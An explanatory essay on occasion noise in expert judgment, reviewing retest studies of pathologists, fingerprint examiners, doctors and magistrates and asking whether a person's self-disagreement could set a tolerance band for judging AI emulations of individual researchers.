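# Occasion noise in expert judgment as a tolerance band for emulating individuals

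## What occasion noise is, and the idea of using it as a tolerance band

Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions, caused by things unrelated to the case. Suppose a researcher scores ten proposals from 1 to 10, intending to recommend every one that gets 6 or more. A month later, the researcher scores the same ten again, mixed into a larger pile with titles and names removed, and doesn't recognise them. In the meantime, nobody has revised the proposals and the researcher has learned nothing relevant to them.

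| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Second score | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Five of the ten scores have changed. The average is 5.5 both times, so the researcher has not become harsher or kinder, but now recommends J instead of E.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised the term "occasion noise" in their 2021 book *Noise*. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth point out in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (2021) that psychologists in that tradition had studied the phenomenon since 1955 under the name "inconsistency".

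### Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise

If twenty researchers score the ten proposals, some will score everything low and others will score everything high, and the spread between their averages is level noise. One researcher may consistently give higher scores to proposals with a formal proof, and another to proposals with a large experiment. Those differences in how particular judges respond to particular cases are stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is whatever would change if the same researcher scored the same proposal on another day. Kahneman and his co-authors use "system noise" for all variation between judgments that ought to be identical.

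Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's split of system noise into level and pattern noise, and Doherty and colleagues quote its further split of pattern noise into a stable part and an occasion part. Putting one into the other gives a single formula:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance, and the variances of independent components add. If level noise were 1.0 points, stable pattern noise 1.2 and occasion noise 0.67, system noise would be √(1.00 + 1.44 + 0.45), or 1.70 points. Removing occasion noise entirely would lower that only to 1.56. The book pays occasion noise less attention partly because its authors tentatively think it is usually the smaller part of pattern noise. In an interview with Evan Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman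 About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called noise within one person "very confusing" and said that system noise was what interested him and his co-authors.

Anyone who wants to imitate one particular researcher has to treat only the occasion term in the formula as noise, because the imitation should reproduce that researcher's severity and lasting tastes. Doherty and colleagues object to the phrase "stable pattern noise" on related grounds. Researchers in their tradition call this a judgment policy, meaning the consistent way a judge weighs the features of a case, and they think differences in policy often reflect honest differences of opinion.

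A 1989 study by Reilly and Doherty provides some evidence that a judgment policy belongs to the person and is more than a statistical convenience. Forty accounting students each rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and the investigators fitted an equation to each student's ratings to get a set of weights. Eleven students came back and tried to pick out their own weights from all forty sets. Seven succeeded, compared with about 0.3 expected from guessing.

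### Bias and new information

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias and noise with teams at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots land close together but off to one side, and noisy if they scatter. The mean squared error of a set of judgments equals bias² + noise², so equal amounts of bias and noise reduce accuracy equally.

Noise can be measured without knowing the correct score. Proposal H got a 6 and then an 8, and that variation is visible whatever score the proposal deserves. Because the measurement does not use the correct score, it cannot detect bias. A researcher who overrates a favourite method by exactly one point every time has a bias but no occasion noise, and rescoring will not reveal the bias.

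A changed answer may also have a reason. In an interview reported by The Conversation, Kahneman gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who declares a match on one occasion and an inconclusive result on another. If the analyst had only the print to look at both times, the change is noise. If someone had mentioned in between that the ballistics evidence pointed elsewhere, Kahneman calls the change bias, since ballistics has no bearing on whether two prints match. Researchers may also change their answers because of relevant news, which the fingerprint example doesn't cover. If the researcher had spent the month reading a convincing refutation of D's method, the lower score for D would be learning, and a good imitation should learn the same thing.

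All of these show up in the data as a changed score. Kahneman also insists that noise can be identified only in a set of judgments. So whether a changed score counts as occasion noise depends on how well the study ruled out the other explanations.

### The retest and its measures

A retest presents the same case to the same person a second time, ideally without their recognising it. After a day, the person may remember their first score and repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are, but after a year they may have changed their mind for good reasons, which makes them look noisier. Investigators disguise the cases and hide them among new ones so that they can keep the interval short.

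When each judge sees each case only once, the data can't show whether a surprising score reflects a lasting preference or the judge's state that day. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, which collected labels for test questions from groups of annotators. They could compute level noise directly, as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, but they left occasion noise in the residual because it is hard to separate. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) likewise separates scientists' overall severity from the weight they put on different attributes of a paper.

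Doherty and colleagues describe fitting an equation to one judge's scores and treating the part it cannot explain as inconsistency, which requires no repeated cases. Roose and Doherty did this in 1976 with sixteen insurance managers judging job candidates. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the managers' judgments of new cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, which leaves between half and four-fifths of the variance unexplained. But the unexplained part also includes every consistent habit that a simple equation misses, such as caring about one feature only when another is absent, so it probably overstates how much a manager's judgments would change on a second look.

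The simplest way to measure consistency in a retest is percent agreement. The researcher gave five of the ten proposals the same score both times, so agreement on scores is 50%. Only the recommendations for E and J changed, so agreement on recommendations is 80%. Both figures measure the researcher's self-agreement, and they differ only because the scores divide the answers more finely than the recommendations do.

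Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for luck. The researcher recommended half the proposals each time, so two unrelated sets of verdicts at that rate would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. A stricter researcher who recommends one proposal in ten, but a different one each time, also has 80% self-agreement. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

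The retest correlation, or retest reliability, measures whether the proposals keep their relative positions. Here it is 0.92, which is high mostly because of the easy cases, such as F, which is strong on any day, and I, which is weak on any day. Among the four proposals that first scored 5 or 6 (B, E, H and J), where the recommendation was in doubt, the correlation is 0.41. Correlation also ignores a uniform shift. If every second score had been exactly one point lower, the correlation would be 1.0 even though no proposal got the same score twice.

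Within-person standard deviation is measured in the units of the scale. The ten differences between first and second scores have a standard deviation of 0.94. Each difference contains the noise of two scorings, so the standard deviation of a single scoring is 0.94/√2, or 0.67 points. If the noise follows a normal curve, 95% of repeat scores should fall within 1.96 × 0.94, or about 1.85 points, of the first. Proposal H's score changed by two points, which is just outside that range.

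*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) measures how consistently Anthropic's Opus model graded identical sets of banking slides on two passes. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items (0.91 for the ten proposals). The model's two passes reached 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another, though the uncertainty intervals extended down to 0.31 and 0.44. Across 34 pairs, the differences had a standard deviation of 4.05 points, so a single deck's score had to change by about 7.9 points to stand out from the judge's own noise.

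The model's shifts also clustered, and decks graded in one session seemed to share an offset. The same could easily happen to a person who scores ten proposals in one irritable afternoon. Because one mood would affect all ten differences, they would be closer to one observation than to ten, and the 0.67 would be much less certain than it looks.

### Emulating a researcher's answers

An output-level emulation of a researcher is a system built to give the answers the researcher would give. Its makers judge it by its answers, not by how it arrives at them. Given the ten proposals, it should return roughly the researcher's scores.

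Some kinds of emulation require more than matching behaviour. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls for "logical" emulation of thought processes rather than physically simulating neurons. The resulting systems would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and people could understand their inner workings. *HugAgent* (2026), a benchmark for simulating the reasoning of individuals, is likewise meant to move from behavioural mimicry to what it calls cognitive alignment. But Conjecture's test of whether someone has built a cognitive emulation is still behavioural, because it requires that replacing the humans in a scheme with emulations not drastically alter how the scheme works. Conjecture doesn't specify how much alteration counts as drastic, and the researcher's retest offers one way to set that threshold.

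People want such systems because there are too few human researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes progress in alignment, or making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, as "bottlenecked by human researchers". *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a "poor-man's version of mind uploading", which would collect everything that a researcher at a group such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written, train the best available language model on it, and repeat the process when a better model comes out. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* adds the safety argument that a model that tries to do what a human would do is less likely to find strange and exploitative actions than one trained to maximise a reward. Its ability would probably level off at or below human level, but people could run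 any number of copies at high speed.

Imitation is no longer the only way around the shortage, and on some tasks it seems to be the weaker one. The agents that Wen and colleagues built do not imitate any particular person, and they outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise fixes for known alignment failures, and the best automated methods outperformed theirs. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. But both sets of tasks came with a score that the agents could try to raise. There is no such score for deciding which of ten proposals deserves a year of work, so a particular person's judgment may still be worth copying there.

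### Three claims about a tolerance band

One commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* proposed asking the emulation and the researcher the same questions and seeing how far their answers differ. This comparison needs a threshold for how large a difference should cause concern. A tolerance band sets the threshold by having the researcher answer the same questions twice, then accepting differences between the emulation and the researcher up to the size of those between the researcher's own two sets of answers. For the ten proposals, that would mean accepting scores within about 1.85 points of the researcher's. The idea contains three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

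One argument for using occasion noise as a tolerance band is that it limits how finely anyone can measure an emulation's fidelity from a single answer. Suppose a researcher scores proposal H a 6 on one occasion and an 8 on another. If one emulation gives H a 6 and another gives it an 8, which of them looks perfect depends on the occasion. Both of the researcher's scores are draws from their response distribution, the set of answers they might give to H on different occasions with the probability of each. Investigators can compare emulations more finely by collecting more scores, because the average of four independent scorings has half the noise of one, and errors also average out across hundreds of proposals.

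Another concerns what is possible. No model can match the person more closely than the person's variation permits. If nothing about H or the researcher's habits determines whether the answer will be 6 or 8, no model can reliably predict which it will be. The best achievable agreement is the prediction ceiling. It differs from self-agreement because a model can always give the person's most typical answer, while the person's own answers vary. The ceiling also depends on the information the model has, so telling it that the researcher had slept badly might raise the ceiling a little.

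Statistics cannot settle whether an emulation is good enough if it matches the researcher as closely as the researcher matches their own earlier scores. The argument that it is good enough starts with a researcher who scores the same proposals in two different months. A laboratory that would have accepted either set of scores has no obvious ground for refusing an emulation that differs from the first set by no more than the second set did. This argument has two weaknesses. Kahneman defines noise as variability that nobody wants, so the width of the band is set by a defect in the researcher's judgment. The researcher's slips also go in both directions and largely cancel over a hundred proposals, whereas an emulation that favours one method by half a point would stay inside the band on every proposal, and every copy of it would favour the same method.

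## Experts given the same case twice

The width of a tolerance band would depend on how often experts change their own answers. Most of the good measurements come from professions in which the case is a fixed object and the expert picks a verdict from a short list. An investigator can show an expert the same unchanged tissue slide or pair of fingerprints months later.

### Pathologists

In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) had 49 pathologists from eight US states each diagnose 60 breast biopsies, using one glass slide per case, and then diagnose the same 60 in a different order at least nine months later. Pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), 84% for benign tissue, and 53% for atypia (cells that look abnormal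 but don't amount to cancer). The 95% confidence interval for atypia was 47% to 59%.

The low figure for atypia probably has two causes. Atypia is in the middle of the scale, so a pathologist who wavers can move an atypical sample up to carcinoma in situ or down to benign, but can only move an invasive cancer down. Atypical tissue is also the most ambiguous to diagnose.

Pathologists also grade cancers by how abnormal the cells look. In a study from the Nottingham pathologist Emad Rakha, 1,675 breast cancers were graded twice on digital slides, three months apart. Agreement between the two sessions, corrected for chance, was 0.65 (kappa). The same cancers had already been graded under an ordinary microscope, and those grades matched the digital ones less closely. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.58 between microscope and digital grades and 0.68 between the two digital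 sessions.

A change of method between readings can be mistaken for occasion noise if nobody controls for it. Schuh, Biazús and colleagues (2015), in *Histopathological grading of breast ductal carcinoma In Situ*, had three breast pathologists grade 43 cases and grade them again after at least six months. Each pathologist used a different grading system, and the kappas for agreement with their own earlier grades ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. In the first round, software worked out the grade from the pathologists' answers to a questionnaire; in the second, they gave the grade themselves. The pathologist with the lowest kappa changed the grade of 11 cases, and the questionnaire had given the higher grade in 9 of them. Occasion noise should push grades up about as often as down, so some of that disagreement probably came from the questionnaire.

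### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic examiners compare a latent print, the partial mark someone leaves on an object, with an exemplar, a clean print taken from a known person. They first decide whether the latent has enough detail to identify someone, enough only to rule people out, or no value. If it has value, they compare the two prints and declare an individualization (the same finger), an exclusion (a different finger) or an inconclusive result.

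Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner got 25 pairs of prints they had already judged and was not told they were repeats. The investigators chose difficult pairs, and found the non-matching ones by searching an FBI database of 580 million fingers for prints that resembled the latent print.

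Examiners reached the same conclusion both times on 85.9% of 645 pairs of prints from different fingers (kappa about 0.64) and on 90.3% of 792 pairs from the same finger (kappa about 0.79). The 90.3% is slightly high because that sample left out pairs the examiner had wrongly excluded in the first test. In a separate retest of 226 wrong exclusions, examiners repeated only 68. Wrong exclusions made up 6.3% of the same-finger pairs in the first test, and including them in that proportion would lower the 90.3% to about 86.5%.

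Examiners rarely reversed a conclusion. Of the 168 changed decisions in the two random samples, 159 moved into or out of "no conclusion". The other nine went from a correct individualization to a wrong exclusion, and no examiner moved from an exclusion to a false individualization. When examiners judged the latent print alone, they were also least consistent about the middle category, latents good enough only to exclude someone. They repeated 55% of those decisions, compared with 93% of their decisions that a latent was good enough to identify someone and 85% of their decisions that it had no value. The 55% is close to the pathologists' 53% for atypia.

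Some of the changes over seven months could have come from learning. Ulery and colleagues could check this because some examiners had seen the same latent twice during the first test, a median of seven days apart. Examiners gave the same answer about whether the latent was good enough to identify someone 92.2% of the time after days and 89.7% after months. So about three-quarters of the disagreement appeared within about a week, when few examiners could have changed their standards much. Some may have remembered their first answer, but that would make the one-week disagreement look smaller than it was and so strengthen the conclusion.

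The errors were unstable too. Five examiners made six false individualizations in the first test. Four of those pairs were retested, and no examiner repeated the mistake. Of the 226 wrong exclusions, 97 became inconclusive on the retest, 47 became correct individualizations and 14 became judgments that the latent had no value. But examiners also wrongly excluded about 3% of the pairs they had not wrongly excluded the first time, and their overall error rate did not change significantly. An examiner was therefore about ten times as likely to make a wrong exclusion on a pair where they had already made one, so the errors were partly persistent. An emulation trained on the first test's answers would learn all 226 wrong exclusions, although the examiners repeated fewer than a third of them.

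### Doctors and forecasters giving numbers

Pathologists and fingerprint examiners sort cases into categories, so a small change of mind near a category boundary looks the same in the data as a large one. Numerical judgments show the size of the change. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 experiment in which Skånér, Strender and Bring gave 27 general practitioners 45 written cases based on actual patients and asked for the probability of heart failure. Five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, between 11 and 20 points apart 25% of the time, and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

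If the differences had followed a normal curve with 62% of them inside ten points, only about 8% would have exceeded 20 points. The excess is roughly seven of the 135 repeated judgments, which is weak evidence against a normal curve. But it fits Mellers and colleagues' observation that some doctors were much more consistent than others. A single band based on the pooled standard deviation would be too wide for the steady doctors and too narrow for the erratic ones, so an emulation of one doctor needs that doctor's own retest.

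The researchers' own experiment tested a different kind of consistency, which is whether a person gives a word like "likely" roughly the same number whatever the event. Participants read sentences such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal" and gave a number for what "likely" meant. Superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored, were at least as consistent as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. But within a survey each person saw each phrase only once, so the data can't show whether a forecaster would give the same sentence the same number a week later.

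### How much evidence there is

Ashton (2000) reviewed the retest studies in which professionals made judgments resembling their everyday work. The studies were concentrated in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Some repeated cases within one session, and others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between the fields and between the two kinds of retest. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the reliability of judgment "quite meager".

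The evidence has gaps even within a single diagnosis. In *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023) searched for research on ductal carcinoma in situ up to October 2021. They found 13 reviews and studies that compared pathologists' readings of the same slides at one time, with at most moderate agreement about low-grade disease. To learn whether pathologists now call some lesions cancer that they once would not have, they also looked for studies comparing readings from different times, but found none. Jackson and colleagues and Schuh and colleagues collected repeat readings after months, but a whole profession's standards could take years to drift.

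| Study | Experts | Repeated cases | Interval | Agreement with own first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | 49 pathologists | 60 breast biopsies each | At least 9 months | 92% invasive cancer, 84% carcinoma in situ, 84% benign, 53% atypia |
| Ulery and colleagues, retest | 72 fingerprint examiners | 25 pairs of prints each | About 7 months | 85.9% for different fingers, 90.3% for the same finger |
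| Ulery and colleagues, first test | Fingerprint examiners | 900 repeats of a latent print | Median 7 days | 92.2% on whether the latent could identify someone |
| Rakha | Pathology graders | 1,675 breast cancers | 3 months | Kappa 0.65 |
| Schuh and colleagues | 3 pathologists | 43 carcinomas in situ | At least 6 months | Kappa 0.57 to 0.67, with a change of method |
| Skånér and co-authors | 27 general practitioners | 5 of 45 written cases | Within one set of cases | 62% of estimates within 10 points |

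The figures in the last column are not comparable with one another, because the experts chose from different numbers of categories and the investigators picked cases of different difficulty, both of which greatly affect agreement. When Ulery and colleagues scored the same decisions about latent prints with three categories instead of two, agreement after seven months fell from 89.7% to 84.6%.

### Borderline cases

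A simple model shows why changes of mind should cluster on borderline cases. Suppose the researcher from the previous section, whose scores for any given proposal vary with a standard deviation of 0.67 points, recommends every proposal that scores above a fixed line. If a proposal's typical score is exactly on the line, two verdicts on it will differ half the time. At half a point from the line they will differ about 35% of the time, at one point about 13%, and at two points about 0.3%.

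In the first test, fingerprint examiners agreed unanimously on whether they could identify the finger for 257 of 389 pairs of prints from the same finger. In the retest, at least one examiner changed their decision on only 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the 132 pairs on which they had disagreed. Ulery and his co-authors attribute much of the inconsistency to examiners making yes-or-no decisions about evidence that varies continuously.

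Examiners also rated the difficulty of each comparison after making it, and those ratings predicted whether they would repeat the decision. The table gives the share of decisions that the same examiner repeated and the share that a different examiner reproduced.

| Examiner's rating | Individualization, same examiner | Individualization, different examiner | Exclusion, same examiner | Exclusion, different examiner |
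|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

This is useful for setting a tolerance band, because a researcher could rate the difficulty of each question while answering it, and the band could be wider for the harder ones. The ratings are an imperfect guide, though, since examiners changed 8% of the individualizations they had not found difficult, and the ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions they would repeat.

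The model with one fixed line is also too simple, because examiners may see different things in the same print. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, had 170 examiners mark the features they relied on. The most important were minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or divides. The number of matching minutiae an examiner marked strongly predicted that examiner's own verdict but only weakly predicted other examiners' verdicts. Of the nine examiners given one pair of prints from the same finger, five judged the latent worthless at first sight and two identified the finger. The study did not retest anyone, but the 2012 paper cites work by Dror and colleagues in which the number of minutiae an examiner noticed changed between test and retest. So an examiner may give a new answer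 because they saw something different or because they applied a different standard, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

Self-agreement therefore depends on the cases as well as the person. Adding a hundred hopeless proposals to the researcher's pile would raise their self-agreement without making their judgment any steadier, and would also raise an emulation's agreement with them. People are most likely to want the researcher's opinion on borderline proposals. An emulation could match the researcher on 95% of a mixed pile and still be close to guessing on the borderline ones, so its makers need to compare it with the researcher separately at each level of difficulty.

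### Disagreement with oneself and with colleagues

Both main studies also measured how often different experts disagreed about the same case. Pathologists in the study by Jackson and colleagues agreed with each other slightly less often than with themselves.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own first reading | Agreement with other pathologists | Own disagreement as a share of disagreement with others |
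|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 82% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |

The last column is one disagreement rate divided by the other, which for atypia is 47% over 57%. Ulery and colleagues report a ratio of about 70% for prints from different fingers.

The ratio has a fairly exact meaning. Suppose that expert *i* answers yes to a particular case with probability *p*ᵢ on any given occasion. Two independent answers from that expert differ with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Answers from two randomly chosen experts differ with probability 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average of the *p*ᵢ. The total variance of the answers splits into a part within experts and a part between them:

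*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

Dividing the within-person disagreement rate by the between-person rate gives the share of the variance that comes from experts varying around their own typical answers. The rest comes from lasting differences between experts. These percentages are approximate because the formula assumes that an expert's two answers are independent, which fails if experts remember their first answers, and because the pathologists' rates are for whole diagnostic categories.

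By this estimate, roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in verdicts on a given case was occasion noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively expected occasion noise to be the smaller part of pattern noise. That looks wrong for trained people sorting difficult cases into a few categories, but it may still hold for other kinds of judgment. Pathologists and fingerprint examiners learn a shared standard, while two researchers judging how promising a research direction is often share much less.

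A pathologist who diagnoses atypia would give the same diagnosis again 53% of the time, and a colleague who knows nothing about that pathologist's habits would match it 43% of the time. Everything distinctive about the individual has to show up in that ten-point gap, and for invasive cancer the gap is only three points. A tolerance band based on self-agreement could easily admit a system that had learned the profession's general standards and nothing about the person. Its makers would also need to compare its answers with those of the person's colleagues to show that they had emulated anyone in particular.

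Wrong exclusions are an exception to the pattern. Examiners repeated 30% of their own, while Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. Examiners differed widely in how often they wrongly excluded a finger, so these errors depended partly on the examiner. A second opinion from another examiner would therefore catch about 81% of wrong exclusions, compared with about 70% for a second look by the same examiner months later.

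### Consistency and expertise

An expert who keeps giving different answers to the same case must be getting some of them wrong, if there is a right answer. The converse doesn't hold, and the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index shows why. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, designed the index for fields where nobody knows the correct answers. They argue that an expert has to treat similar cases similarly and also has to tell different cases apart. Someone who gives every proposal a 5 is perfectly consistent and has no expertise at all. The index combines the two requirements as a ratio:

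CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

With numerical scores, discrimination is the mean square between cases and inconsistency is the mean square between repeated answers to the same case, so the index is calculated in the same way as an F-ratio in analysis of variance. For the ten proposals in the previous section, the mean square is 9.89 between proposals and 0.40 within proposals, so the researcher's index is about 25.

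A second researcher might rank the ten proposals from 1 to 10 by length, and on the second occasion swap two neighbouring proposals of nearly equal length. This researcher's index would be about 182, seven times the first researcher's, although length is a poor guide to merit. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, accordingly call a high index necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

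The researchers tested how closely the index follows accuracy on tasks with known answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, doing each problem twice, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. Participants were ranked by the index and by their average error, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer matched the accuracy ranking better, but that method depends on the group being roughly right.

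The index also varies with difficulty and training. Weiss and colleagues cite a simulation of air traffic control in which controllers' index values fell as the number of planes rose. With training, the values kept improving long after the number of accidents had stopped falling. So the index reflects some aspect of skill, and one could use it to decide whether a researcher is worth emulating. If a researcher's index is close to 1, their scores for one proposal on two occasions differ about as much as their scores for different proposals, and they have very little stable judgment to copy.

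The index cannot measure how faithful the emulation is. A program that always returns the same output for the same input has zero inconsistency, so its index is infinite if it scores at least two proposals differently. This holds whether the program copies the researcher faithfully or just sorts proposals by length.

### Limits of these designs

Each expert in these studies judged each repeated case only twice, so the investigators had to pool answers across people and cases to estimate variation. Pooling hides how the variation is distributed. Suppose an expert agrees with their earlier verdict on 75% of yes-or-no cases. They might be somewhat unsure about every case, giving their usual answer about 85% of the time, or they might be certain about half the cases and equally likely to give either answer on the rest. A sensible tolerance band would be the same for every case in the first situation,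 but zero for half the cases in the second. Distinguishing the two would require more than two answers per case or a good independent measure of difficulty.

Experts who remember a case may look more consistent than they are. Spacing the two sittings far apart, reordering the cases and not telling the experts about the repeat make this less likely, but don't rule it out. The experts may also have looked less consistent than they are at work, where they have more chances to correct themselves. Ulery and colleagues did not let examiners revisit a decision, whereas an examiner in a forensic laboratory usually has hours or days to reconsider before reporting and can consult a colleague. The researchers say that their results might understate how repeatable decisions are in practice, and that examiners who know they are taking a test may be more or less cautious than usual.

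The examiners who took the retest may also have differed from those who didn't. Only 72 of the 169 examiners in the first fingerprint test took it, and in the first test those 72 had wrongly excluded matching prints more often than the others (8.8% of comparisons versus 6.4%).

The fixed scale is a larger obstacle to applying these numbers to a researcher. Two diagnoses are either the same or different, and two probabilities differ by a definite amount. But a researcher also writes things like comments on a proposal or a plan for the next experiment, and two versions written a month apart will almost never be identical. Someone has to decide which differences count, and that decision will largely determine how consistent the researcher appears. Someone who checks only whether both sets of comments recommend the project will find far more agreement than someone who compares their reasons.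 The retest and the comparison with the emulation would have to use the same rule, and the people applying it would add their own noise.

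## Judges and other professionals observed at work

In court, judges almost never see the same case twice, because a case normally ends with the ruling, and a defendant who comes back has a new charge or a longer record. Evidence on how much judges vary from one occasion to the next therefore comes from a few studies that gave judges the same written case twice, and from others that looked for irrelevant influences on rulings in real courts.

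### The same file twice

When a hearing is adjourned, magistrates in England and Wales, most of them part-time lay people, decide whether to grant the defendant bail, grant it with conditions such as a curfew, or send the defendant to custody. For *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) posted booklets of 41 invented cases to courts around the country, and 81 magistrates completed them. Each case listed nine facts, including the offence, the defendant's record and what the prosecution wanted. The last seven cases repeated earlier ones with only the defendant's name changed.

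The average kappa between first and second decisions was 0.69. The magistrates' usual mix of decisions would produce about 45% agreement by chance, so a kappa of 0.69 corresponds to repeating roughly 83% of decisions. Twenty-nine magistrates repeated all seven decisions, while 12 had kappas below 0.40.

Luck could account for much of the difference between those magistrates, though some probably were steadier than others. If every magistrate had the same 83% chance of repeating any decision, about 22 of the 81 would still repeat all seven, and about eight would repeat four or fewer, which roughly corresponds to a kappa below 0.40 here. Seven repeated cases per person can show how consistent a group is, but they are too few to set a tolerance band for one of its members. Estimating one magistrate's self-agreement to within five percentage points would take about 220 repeated cases.

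The 83% probably overstates how often magistrates would agree with themselves on different days. They had three weeks to return the booklet, but many may have finished it in one sitting, in which case the same mood could have affected both answers to a repeated case. Some may also have recognised the repeats. The booklet always supplied all nine facts, whereas the information given in real hearings varies more. Dhami's study also included observations of 342 hearings in two courts, and the defendant's job or education came up in only 13% of them.

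Dhami, quoted in The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, said that lay magistrates work only 35 half-days a year, which makes it hard for them to become consistent. Her data give this explanation little support. Years on the bench barely correlated with consistency (0.11). The nine full-time professionals in the sample had an average consistency of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the lay magistrates, but with so few professionals that gap could easily be chance.

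The magistrates' confidence did not predict their consistency either. They rated their certainty at 8.3 out of 10 on average, and the correlation between a magistrate's average confidence and consistency was 0.00. In a later experiment with 132 magistrates, Dhami gave one group extra information about each defendant's ties to the community. That group was slightly more confident than the other (8.5 versus 8.2) but not significantly more consistent (kappas of 0.63 and 0.60). The fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings were more informative, but they compared individual decisions, whereas Dhami's averages compare magistrates.

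### How much of the disagreement between judges is occasion noise

In *Sentencing Disparity* (McFatter, 1986), nine state judges from Louisiana and Texas sentenced the same offenders on two occasions. McFatter separated three sources of disparity, which correspond to level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. For most of the 13 crimes, the main source was the judges' own inconsistency. He contrasts this with principled disagreement, which might explain why two judges view the same crime differently.

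In Dhami's bail cases, occasion noise seems to have made up less than half of the variation on a given case, compared with 70% to 80% for pathologists and fingerprint examiners. On an average case, 31% of the magistrates did not make the most common decision. By the same formula as for the pathologists, two magistrates picked at random would disagree at least 39% of the time. The magistrates disagreed with themselves on about 17% of cases.

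Study design may explain part of the difference. McFatter's judges gave their two sentences on separate occasions, so a change of mood between them could affect the results, while Dhami's magistrates saw both versions in one booklet. A sentence can also change by a few months, whereas a bail decision has only three options. But nine judges is a small sample, and legal training may matter too. The share of disagreement that comes from occasion noise seems to depend heavily on the task, so using a figure from judges or pathologists for a researcher scoring proposals would be unwise.

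### Predicting individual magistrates

Dhami also modeled each magistrate, so her thesis is one of the few studies that compare a person's consistency with how well a model predicts that person. The most successful model, the Matching Heuristic, checks the facts of a case in order of importance. It predicts a punitive decision (conditions or custody) as soon as it finds a fact that usually goes with a punitive decision from that magistrate. For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version checked just one fact. The model matched 74% of the decisions used to build it and 66% of decisions on seven new cases.

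Dhami expected the models to fit consistent magistrates better, but the correlation between a magistrate's consistency and the model's fit was −0.23 on the original cases and 0.05 on the new ones. In the later experiment, all four such correlations were negative, from −0.13 to −0.31. She offers no explanation.

There are two likely reasons. Inconsistency limits a model's accuracy only once the model has captured nearly everything stable about the person, and a model based on one fact was probably far from that. The two measures also treat lopsided decisions differently. If a magistrate imposes conditions on almost everyone, a model can easily match a high percentage of the decisions, but one stray decision can greatly reduce that magistrate's kappa. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence against a prediction ceiling, though they do show that a model's score can rise or fall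 for reasons unrelated to the person's consistency.

### Inferring inconsistency from a shift in the average

Court rulings can reveal inconsistency even if no case is heard twice. Suppose judges grant 40% of requests in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, and requests are assigned to the two times at random. The two sets of requests should then be equally strong on average. If the same judges sat at both times, some of them must have treated some requests differently because of the time of day.

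Let *m*ᵢ be the probability that a judge grants request *i* in the morning, and *a*ᵢ the probability in the afternoon. No one can observe both for the same request, but with random scheduling, the difference between the two grant rates estimates the average of *m*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ over all requests. If that average isn't zero, *m*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ must differ for at least some requests. The gap is also the minimum share of rulings that depend on the time of day, so with a gap of ten points, at least ten requests in every hundred would have had a different outcome at the other time.

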